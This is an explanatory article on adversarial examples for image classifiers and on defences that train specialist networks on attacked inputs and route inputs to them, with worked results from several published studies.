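# Adversarially trained specialist networks as a second defence layer, and how attacked inputs are routed to them

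## What is an attacked input, and what is a second layer of specialists meant to add?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacked input, or adversarial example, is one that someone has altered slightly to make the network return a wrong label. One defence keeps the original networks for ordinary inputs and adds specialists, which are networks trained on attacked inputs. A router then selects which network classifies each new input, or sets how much weight each network's output gets. Most research on this defence concerns images.

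The standard example of an attacked input is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern computed from the network's gradients. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" (described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). No pixel value changes by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the last bit of an 8-bit pixel value.

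Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n, which is large for an image, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

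### Norms, budgets and accuracy

An attacker free to change anything could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and nobody would call the new label a mistake. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual numbers in the image. The p-norm, in the form that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use, is

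‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the l1 norm, the total of the changes. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean norm, or straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, only the largest single change matters, and this is called the maximum norm, often written l∞.

The norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection common in robustness research, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, a common budget, produces a change of about 0.03 in the maximum norm, 1.7 in the Euclidean norm and 96 in the l1 norm. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all three, so it is the larger change in the maximum norm and the smaller in the other two. A robustness figure therefore means little without both ε and the norm.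 Attacks that share a method or a norm bound make up an attack family.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c. A second image z is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, lies within distance ε of x, and gets its highest score for a class other than c. The attacker can accept any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or choose one beforehand (a targeted attack).

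Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error comes from inputs the network misclassifies even without an attack. Boundary error comes from inputs it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across.

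Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. Averaging over several attacks can also overstate robustness. If two attacks each cause errors on a different 30% of the inputs, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack, but the system classifies only 40% of the inputs correctly under both. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set, which is 40% in this example.

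### How attackers compute the change

Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y of input x a low probability. The attacker holds θ fixed and raises the loss by changing x. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

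The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each input number to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component and changes every number by ε, the most that a maximum-norm limit of ε allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack:

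xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

If a step leaves the budget, the projection Π moves the result back inside. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators restart it several times. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker follows the gradient's direction instead of the signs of its components.

Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack looks for the smallest change to an input that succeeds. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that vanishes once the network gives the label the attacker wants. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size; FAB, which searches for a nearby decision boundary; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it.

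### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. When a system has a second layer, "white-box" is ambiguous unless it is clear which parts of the system the attacker can access.

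A static attack is one that the attacker computes against the original models alone, ignoring the specialists and the router. It is white-box relative to the original models, whose gradients it needs, but not relative to the whole system, and papers label it differently. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, call such attacks black-box when they test a defended system with them, because the attacker has not seen the defence. The specialists trained on exactly this kind of input, so a static attack is about the easiest test for them, and readers who miss how the attack was computed can easily overestimate the result.

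In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access even to the original models, so they train or borrow a substitute network, compute attacked inputs on it, and submit those inputs to the target. This often works because networks with different architectures and training sets tend to misclassify the same altered inputs.

A white-box attack on the whole system computes gradients through the router and all the networks behind it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how that defence works. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker with full access can also run an off-the-shelf attack that isn't designed for the defence. If a router switches abruptly between networks, for instance, its gradient may give PGD no useful information, and an adaptive attacker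 would write a new objective that includes fooling the router. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for evaluating defences.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by giving equal weight to the loss on each clean input and the loss on its FGSM version. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem:

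min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack: for each training input, find the allowed change that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. In practice PGD stands in for the inner maximum, and since the weights keep changing, the attack has to start afresh at every update. That makes the method expensive. (Specialists that train against frozen original models escape this particular cost, since their target stands still.)

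A more awkward drawback of adversarial training is that it usually lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Each of d further features is mostly noise, with variance 1, but its mean is shifted slightly toward the correct label, by an amount η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these weak features has the same sign as the correct label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them heavily.

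Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. The attacker can then move the weak features' mean from η on the correct side to η on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on them falls below 1% accuracy. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 barely changes it, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes a network toward using only the strong feature, because an attacker can reverse the weak ones even though they help on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off on this task. A classifier that gets a share e of clean inputs wrong has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack.

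Operators of real services are reluctant to trade accuracy on clean inputs for robustness, since most of their inputs are presumably clean. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) name this loss of accuracy as an important reason why practitioners hesitate to adopt robust models (*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*). The motive for a second layer is to avoid the loss, which may be possible if the original networks keep handling clean inputs and other networks handle the attacked ones.

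The theorem gives some reason for caution, because it covers every classifier, and a router with several networks behind it is itself a classifier. In the artificial task, an attacked input from class +1 has its weak features shifted to match class −1. It then looks exactly like a clean input from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so no router could tell the two apart. Photographs may be an easier case, since Bai and colleagues cite work arguing that high accuracy and robustness can be achieved together on the standard image benchmarks. A second layer can help only if attacked images carry traces that clean images lack, or if the attacker fails to account for part of the system.

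### The four parts of the design

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences train the classifier to classify attacked inputs correctly, use a separate classifier to detect and reject them, or try to remove the alteration from the image. A second layer of specialists combines the first two approaches by detecting attacked inputs and then classifying them instead of rejecting them.

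Rando and colleagues built a compact version, which shows all four parts.

1. The original model stays frozen. Theirs is a vision transformer, which turns each image into a list of 1,536 numbers, with a small classification layer (a "head") on top. Where several networks share the job, they form a fixed ensemble, and the attacker targets their combined output.
2. The attack set consists of training images altered by PGD to fool the original model, each with its correct label.
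3. The specialist learns to classify the attack set. Here it is only a second head on the same frozen transformer, though a specialist can also be an entire network.
4. The router is a detector, a classifier that predicts whether an input has been attacked. It reads the same 1,536 numbers and passes the image to the specialist if it puts the probability of an attack above 50%.

Their paper also shows a photograph of a pelican that a classifier with the full list of ImageNet classes labels "kite" after an attack with ε = 0.03. If that classifier were the original model, the detector would give the clean photograph a low probability of attack, say 4%, and the system would use the original head's label, "pelican", without the specialist. For the attacked photograph, the original head would output "kite", but the detector would give a high probability of attack, say 97%, so the system would use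 the specialist's label instead. The specialist would have a fair chance of outputting "pelican" because it was trained on attacked images with their true labels.

The detector can mistake a clean pelican image for an attacked one and send it to a specialist that may never have trained on clean images. It can also miss an attacked image, which then goes to the network the attacker designed it to fool.

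Choosing one network and taking its answer as final is hard routing. The alternative is soft gating, which averages the networks' output probabilities. With one original model and one specialist, the system's output is

p(x) = (1 − w(x)) · p_original(x) + w(x) · p_specialist(x)

where the weight w(x) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the input. Bai and colleagues use this form with a detector that sets the weight, although their second network can be any robust classifier and need not have trained on attacks against the first. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, gate nine networks softly: one trained on clean images, four on FGSM attacks and four on PGD attacks. They depart from the basic design in another way, because they go on to train all nine together with the gate, so no untouched original remains.

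### Specialists in attacks and specialists in classes

The word "specialist" also has an earlier, different meaning in this field. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) noticed that attacked images from a given class tend to be misclassified into a few wrong classes. For each of K classes, they therefore put the labels that account for at least 80% of the confusions in one group and the remaining labels in another. They train one specialist network per group, using only clean images of the classes in that group, and a generalist network on all the classes.

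Each class is then covered by exactly K + 1 networks, one from each pair plus the generalist. If all K + 1 vote for the same class, the system averages their outputs to get its answer. If no class gets its full set of votes, the system averages the outputs of all the networks, which lowers confidence, and it can reject the input. The method uses attacked images to form the groups but does not train any network on them. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) develops the same idea and presents the absence of adversarial training as an advantage. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that the 2017 ensemble did not withstand an adaptive attacker.

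A class specialist covers only a few labels and has never been trained on attacked images. It is useful because its disagreement with other specialists lets the system decline to answer. An attack specialist must cover every label, because it has to recover the right one from an attacked image that the original model has already misclassified.

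## How are specialists trained on attacks against a fixed ensemble?

A specialist learns from images that fool the original networks, each paired with its true label. Because the originals never change, a developer can build the whole training set before training starts:

1. Train N networks on clean data and freeze their weights.
2. Average their output probabilities: p̄(x) = (p₁(x) + … + p_N(x)) / N.
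3. For each training image x with label y, run an attack such as PGD against p̄, and store the altered image with the label y.
4. Copy one of the frozen networks.
5. Fine-tune the copy on the stored images.
6. Attack a set of held-out images in the same way, and measure the copy's accuracy on them and on their clean versions.

Averaging makes the attack work against the group rather than just one network. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) reports that attacks computed on a group transfer better when the group is larger and its members differ more. A developer can also average the losses, or the logits, which are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report that all three choices perform about equally well in *PubDef*, a defence that trains a network on attacks against public models.

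An attack can fool an ensemble that averages its members' predictions without fooling every member. Suppose that, after an attack, three networks assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70 to the correct class, and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.25 to one wrong class. The averages are 0.28 and 0.67, so the ensemble is wrong even though the third network is right. A copy of the third network would learn little from this image compared with a copy of either of the others.

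Copying a member also has an advantage over training a new network from scratch, because iterative attacks tend to be specific to the weights they were computed on. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked one Inception v3 network and tested the images that fooled it on a second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Of these images, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the second network, compared with only 13% of those made with an iterative attack aimed at the first network's least probable class. A new network might therefore classify many of the stored images correctly without learning much from them.

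### How the loss differs from adversarial training

Write L̄(x, y) for the loss of the averaged output and φ for the specialist's weights. The attack and the training then have separate objectives:

δ̄(x) = the allowed δ that maximises L̄(x + δ, y)

min over φ of E[ L(φ, x + δ̄(x), y) ]

The specialist's weights φ do not affect δ̄(x), so its training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed data set. In Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, the attack targets the network being trained, so every update to φ can change which δ is worst. Training on a fixed data set is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee, because δ̄(x) is only one of the allowed changes. The specialist's loss on a stored image cannot exceed its loss under the worst allowed change, but training can push the loss on stored images close to zero and leave the worst-case loss high.

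The fixed data set saves a lot of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues measure training time in units of T, the time one epoch (one pass through the training data) of adversarial training takes. They attack four public models and make four altered versions of every image on each, which takes 16T. Each epoch of training then takes only 0.2T, so 50 epochs bring the total to 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. The stored images can also be reused to train more specialists. At these rates, four specialists would take 56T, compared with 200T for four adversarially trained networks.

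### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Training on attacks against fixed models goes back to Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They wanted to fix a weakness in how researchers then defended networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Running PGD at every update took a lot of computation at that scale, so Kurakin and colleagues had used a one-step attack, step-LL, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that favours the least likely class. Their network classified 73.9% of step-LL images correctly at ε = 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255), compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. But it classified only 1.5% correctly against the iterative version of the same attack.

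Tramèr and colleagues attribute this failure to a degenerate solution. A network can reach a low loss on one-step attacks by resisting every change within the budget, but it can also do so by curving its loss surface sharply around each image, so that the gradient points in a direction useless to the attacker. The attack then produces harmless images, and the network stays vulnerable to better attacks. Training can settle on this solution because the network's weights determine both the attack and the answer.

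Their measurements support the explanation. On an ordinary Inception v3, step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the network trained against step-LL it reached only 7%. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack used that network's gradients and 36.3% when the attack came from a different, undefended network. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this reversal points to misleading gradients. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.

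Frozen networks prevent this because training cannot alter their gradients. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues pick a network to attack at random from the one being trained and two or three frozen ones, then replace half the images with attacked versions. Their method differs from the six steps above because it attacks one network at a time instead of an average, and sometimes attacks the network being trained.

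The table gives Tramèr and colleagues' error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. The last column is the highest error under any of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean images | Step-LL on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, attacks on itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
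| Inception v3, plus two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, plus three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, attacks on itself only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, plus two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third frozen network barely helped against transferred attacks. It also raised the error under attacks on the trained network itself from 30.0% to 43.3%, because that network was now trained on such attacks less often. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of networks used to generate attacks.

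The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to attack an average of several networks instead of single ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on an ensemble of three networks were no stronger against their defence than attacks on the networks one by one, and Sitawarin and colleagues found the same for theirs. But *CARE* (2024), a study of security classifiers, reports that training on attacks against an ensemble stopped more than 95% of transferred attacks, compared with 80% for training on attacks against a single small network. The gain may depend on how good a stand-in the single network is.

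Tramèr and colleagues entered their Inception ResNet v2 in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, where it came first of 70 entries in the opening round with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The eventual winner, which used a denoising technique, also averaged 95.3% in the final, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. An entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network had an accuracy of at least 53.6% under every attack.

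The method did not protect against white-box attacks that take several steps or begin with a random step. Error rates under these attacks were about as high as for the network trained only on attacks against itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under transferred attacks, provided that future attacks are not much stronger on average than those in training. Researchers have kept improving transferred attacks since then. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that transfers better than earlier ones to networks of many designs.

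### Label leaking

Attack samples can also reveal their true labels. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and a network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern. Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect and named it label leaking. Their network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). When they trained and tested with step-LL, which doesn't use the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

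*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation because it found label leaking even with attacks that did not use the true label. It attributes the effect to one-step training itself, after which a small step from a clean image in the attack's direction can lower the network's loss. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) still trains with FGSM despite label leaking, because FGSM was a stronger attack than the two variants that avoid the true label.

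A specialist can learn to read the label from the attack's pattern because all its samples come from one unchanging source. It will then do well on held-out images attacked in the same way, but may fail on images attacked differently. Iterative attacks make this shortcut less likely. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign, though a specialist trained only on attacked images might show it because it has forgotten how to classify clean ones.

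### What goes into the training set, and which layers change

Kurakin and colleagues mix clean and attacked images. In a batch of m images, of which k are attacked, their loss is

[ sum of clean losses + λ · (sum of attacked losses) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

They set m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so attacked images make up half the batch but carry only 23% of the weight. On ImageNet this worked better than using batches of attacked images alone, though other researchers had done that on small data sets without losing clean accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues weight clean and attacked images equally. On CIFAR-10 their network scores 96.1% on clean images, compared with 96.3% for an undefended network. It scores 88.6% under the most damaging of 264 transferred attacks.

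Training on attacked inputs alone can also work. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains an autoencoder network this way to repair images before they reach the classifier, and reports no loss of accuracy on clean images. The case for training only on attacked images is stronger in a routed system, because the original networks handle most clean inputs. But the router will sometimes send a clean image to the specialist by mistake, and including some clean images in the training set is an easy way to prepare the specialist for this.

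Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, protect clean performance in two other ways. Their system is a close recent relative of the specialist design. It fine-tunes two public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (its features), on attacked images, and trains a third encoder on clean images only. The fine-tuning loss has two terms:

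loss = (classification loss on attacked images) + λ · (feature loss)

The feature loss grows as the feature distances between attacked images depart from those between their clean versions. Minimizing this loss limits how much of its original knowledge an encoder loses. Fine-tuning can erode this knowledge. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier fine-tuning method that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

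A developer can fine-tune the whole specialist or only its last layers, as Rando and colleagues did with their second head on a frozen transformer. When each update needs a new attack, training fewer layers saves relatively little time. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) points out that generating the attacks takes most of the time, and tuning fewer weights doesn't shorten that step. With stored samples, the attacks have already been generated, so training fewer layers saves a larger share of the time. However, the new last layers can only use the information that the frozen layers pass on, which the attack was computed to corrupt. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead trains a robust pre-processor for a large pre-trained model that stays frozen.

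Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a single attack size ε made a network robust only to that size, so they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the most important factor in choosing public source models was how they had been trained. They use one model from each of four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training in the maximum norm, adversarial training in the Euclidean norm, and training against image corruptions such as blur. Leaving out the Euclidean model lowered robust accuracy by 28.5%, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it by 31.7%. Going from four models to 24 raised robust accuracy by only about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1%. All these tests used only maximum-norm attacks, and robustness often carries over poorly from one attack family to another.

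### Dividing attack samples among several networks

A developer who has several kinds of attack sample can train one specialist on each kind or one network on all of them. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the two approaches using PGD attacks on four public models. They trained four networks, each on the samples from one public model. If the attacker picks a source at random and the defender picks a network at random, each using the probabilities that serve them best, the expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained on all four sets of samples scored between 90.4% and 96.3% on each set.

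That comparison understates how well specialists could do in a routed system, because the defender picks a network without looking at the image. A router uses the image to choose, so it could do much better than 73%. But it would have to choose very accurately to match a single network that exceeds 90% on every source without routing.

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, divide the samples by how well each network already copes with them. Their method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), attacks the combined output of an ensemble, so that the samples are hard for the group as a whole, and assigns each sample to one member. Under the hard version of the rule, the sample goes to the member that gives the correct class the highest probability. The soft version ranks the N members by that probability and draws one at random. The member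 in rank r receives the sample with probability

2^(N − r) / (2^N − 1)

With eight members, the top-ranked member receives the sample about 50% of the time, the next 25%, and the lowest 0.4%. Each member is therefore trained mainly on hard images that it can almost classify, and the randomness limits the effect of ranking errors.

iGAT adds two terms to whatever loss the ensemble already uses. One is the classification loss of each member on its assigned samples. The other applies only when the combined output is wrong, and equals −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability that any member gives to any class. It is largest when a member is very confident while the ensemble gets the image wrong.

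The theory behind iGAT concerns pairs of similar images from different classes, which become harder to tell apart when a defence smooths the loss surface. Deng and Mu prove that two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the maximum, make fewer errors on these pairs on average than one network. The proof assumes that each network is already fairly good, meaning that with a probability of at least 42.5% it classifies one image of the pair correctly with a high score and the other incorrectly with a lower score. Deng and Mu chose their assignment rule to help the ensemble's members keep meeting this condition. The theorem covers only two networks of a simple type and does not show that the rule improves anything.

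Deng and Mu tested the rule on CIFAR-10 by applying iGAT to an ensemble trained with a method called ADP and attacking it with PGD. Accuracy was 46.25% with the soft rule, 44.21% with the hard rule, 42.60% with random assignment and 41.31% when each sample went to the member that handled it worst. Training members on samples they already handled fairly well therefore worked better than using the samples to repair their weaknesses.

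Deng and Mu tested iGAT on four existing kinds of ensemble, each with eight small networks and a budget of 8/255. The gain of "up to 17%" in their abstract is relative. The ADP ensemble's accuracy under PGD rose from 39.63% to 46.27%, or 6.6 percentage points. Its accuracy rose from 35.53% to 40.36% under AutoAttack and from 82.14% to 84.96% on clean inputs. The other three ensembles gained between 0.1 and 1.8 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with averaged outputs, but one of them lost 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. These gains are modest, but the attacks targeted the finished ensemble, which is a harder test than a static attack. iGAT also doesn't keep the original networks frozen, because it trains the same networks it attacks.

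### What a fixed target implies

A specialist trained only on stored samples is never trained against attacks on itself. For example, the network from Sitawarin and colleagues withstands transferred attacks well, but PGD with enough steps and access to its weights reduces its accuracy to 0%. Keeping the weights secret is not enough either, because Square Attack, which only submits images and reads the outputs, cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image, while the best adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to defend against such queries raised the network's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%.

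Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared training on stored and renewed attack samples. They trained small networks to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One network learned from PGD samples computed once against a frozen model, and another from samples renewed against itself throughout training. They measured each finished network's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, with and without a PGD attack. Random guessing would score 50%. Without an attack, the network trained on stored samples scored slightly higher, at 78.61% against 77.53%. Under attack at ε = 0.3, the network trained on stored samples scored 4.45% and the one trained on renewed samples scored 74.20%.

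An undefended network kept 62.75% under the same attack, so training on stored samples did far worse than no defence. The network may have learned to treat the attack's small shifts as a clue to the correct label, as in label leaking, and a new attack could then reverse the clue. The experiment used tabular data and a single frozen model, so the damage may be smaller for images and ensembles. But the validation in step 6 would miss this kind of failure because it attacks only the frozen ensemble, so a developer needs to attack the specialist as well.

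Starting PGD from new random points against the same frozen ensemble adds variety and stops the specialist from memorising particular alterations, but the attacks still never probe the specialist's own weaknesses. Including some attacks on the specialist, as Tramèr and colleagues did, partly addresses this, though one-step attacks bring back the risk of misleading gradients. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) drops the fixed target and trains a whole ensemble against multi-step attacks as if it were one network. This improved robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but every update again requires a new attack, now on all the networks at once.

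## How well did one complete system of this kind work?

Rando and colleagues tested the compact system described earlier, in which a detector switches between two heads on one frozen vision transformer. They presented the work as a poster at a 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning workshop. The experiment was small and ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the paper's appendix lists the accuracy of each part on its own and of every pairing of three detectors with three specialists, so a reader can work out which part caused each failure.

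The transformer comes from DINO, a method for training image networks without labels that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A developer can then freeze the trained network and fit a linear classifier to its features. With the small version that Rando and colleagues used, such a classifier labels 77.0% of ImageNet images correctly.

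Rando and colleagues made the task easier by merging 311 ImageNet classes into nine: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They had 93,600 training images and 3,600 validation images, split equally among the nine classes, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

All the training attacks targeted a single frozen model, the undefended transformer with its original head. The researchers ran PGD with maximum-norm budgets of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1, and trained one detector and one specialist at each budget. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the middle budget is close to the common 8/255. The smallest is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in an ordinary file would erase most of the change.

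The detector and the specialist are each a single linear layer. Together they have about 17,000 weights, compared with 21 million in the transformer, which runs only once per image. The second layer therefore adds almost no computation.

### The main results

The table gives validation accuracy for the system whose detector and specialist were both trained at ε = 0.03. The last column gives the accuracy of a defence without a router, which trains one head on the same frozen transformer using a mix of clean images and PGD images at ε = 0.03. This is Ensemble Adversarial Training with a single frozen source. Every attack targets the undefended model except the last, which targets a DINO transformer four times as large.

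| Input | Undefended | Routed system | One head, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.3% | 96.9% | 93.3% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 89.2% | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 91.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 1.5% | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 3.1% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| C&W | 0.1% | 5.7% | 86.6% |
| PGD from the larger transformer, ε = 0.03 | 7.7% | 43.3% | 66.0% |

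The routed system worked as designed on clean images, where it lost only 0.4 percentage points, and on the attack it was trained on. It beat the single head on clean images and on PGD at the two larger budgets, but did worse on the other six attacks. Averaged over all eight attacks, the single head scored 87.3%, the routed system 72.6% and the undefended model 24.0%. Rando and colleagues therefore call the single head the most robust defence they tried.

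The routed system's accuracy varies widely across attacks, which the averages don't show. Its union accuracy over these attacks cannot exceed 5.7%, its accuracy on C&W, while the single head's could be as high as 66.0%. The router might still be the better choice for a service that receives almost only clean images, because its accuracy on them is 3.6 points higher. But if every attacker used C&W, the single head would be more accurate overall once attacks made up about 4% of the inputs.

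### A specialist that scores far below chance on clean images

The specialist trained at ε = 0.03 correctly classifies 99.86% of PGD images at that budget but only 0.61% of clean images, or 22 of the 3,600 in the validation set. Random guessing would get about 400 right, and so would a specialist that had learned nothing useful about clean images. Because this specialist scores far lower, its output must depend on the true class in a way that almost always excludes that class.

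A likely explanation, which Rando and colleagues did not test, is that the specialist identifies the class from the direction in which the attack moved the image's features. In a toy case with one feature and two classes, clean cats have the value −1, clean dogs have +1, and the original head outputs "dog" for anything above zero. An attack that raises the loss as far as possible might move cats up to +3 and dogs down to −3. A specialist trained only on attacked images would then learn the opposite rule, "cat" above zero, and would classify every attacked image correctly but every clean image incorrectly.

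The other measurements fit this account. The same specialist gets only 2.2% of PGD images right at ε = 0.001, where the attack has hardly moved the features. The specialist trained at ε = 0.1 gets only 0.31% of clean images right, while the one trained at ε = 0.001, whose training images were nearly clean, gets 96.8%.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) documented a similar effect in networks trained on one-step attacks against themselves. One CIFAR-10 network classified 99.3% of FGSM images correctly, 75.9% of clean images and 0.1% of PGD images. He and colleagues also computed FGSM changes from random labels. A network trained at ε = 16/255 then gave the random label for more than 90% of the images, so its output depended mainly on the change rather than the picture. In the 99.3% network, removing a single first-layer channel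 cut FGSM accuracy to 13.0% and barely affected clean accuracy.

The random-label test would also be a good check on the DINO specialist. Label leaking may not affect this specialist, because Kurakin and colleagues saw it disappear with iterative attacks such as PGD, although their attacks did not all come from one fixed source.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes an earlier detection method that deliberately uses the displacement. The method adds random noise to an image and measures how much each other class gains on the class the network chose. If a gain is unusually large, it marks the image as attacked and changes the label to the class that gained the most. The displacement can therefore sometimes be used to recover the correct class, but a specialist that depends on it will mislabel images without the expected displacement, whether clean or attacked.

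### Separating routing errors from classification errors

The router can choose the wrong head, and the head it chooses can give the wrong label. For any one kind of input, such as clean images or C&W images, let r be the share that the router sends to the specialist. Then

accuracy ≈ (1 − r) · A(original) + r · A(specialist)

where A is each head's accuracy on that kind of input. The formula would be exact if each A covered only the images that the head actually receives. Using accuracies over all the images assumes that the router's choice has nothing to do with how difficult an image is.

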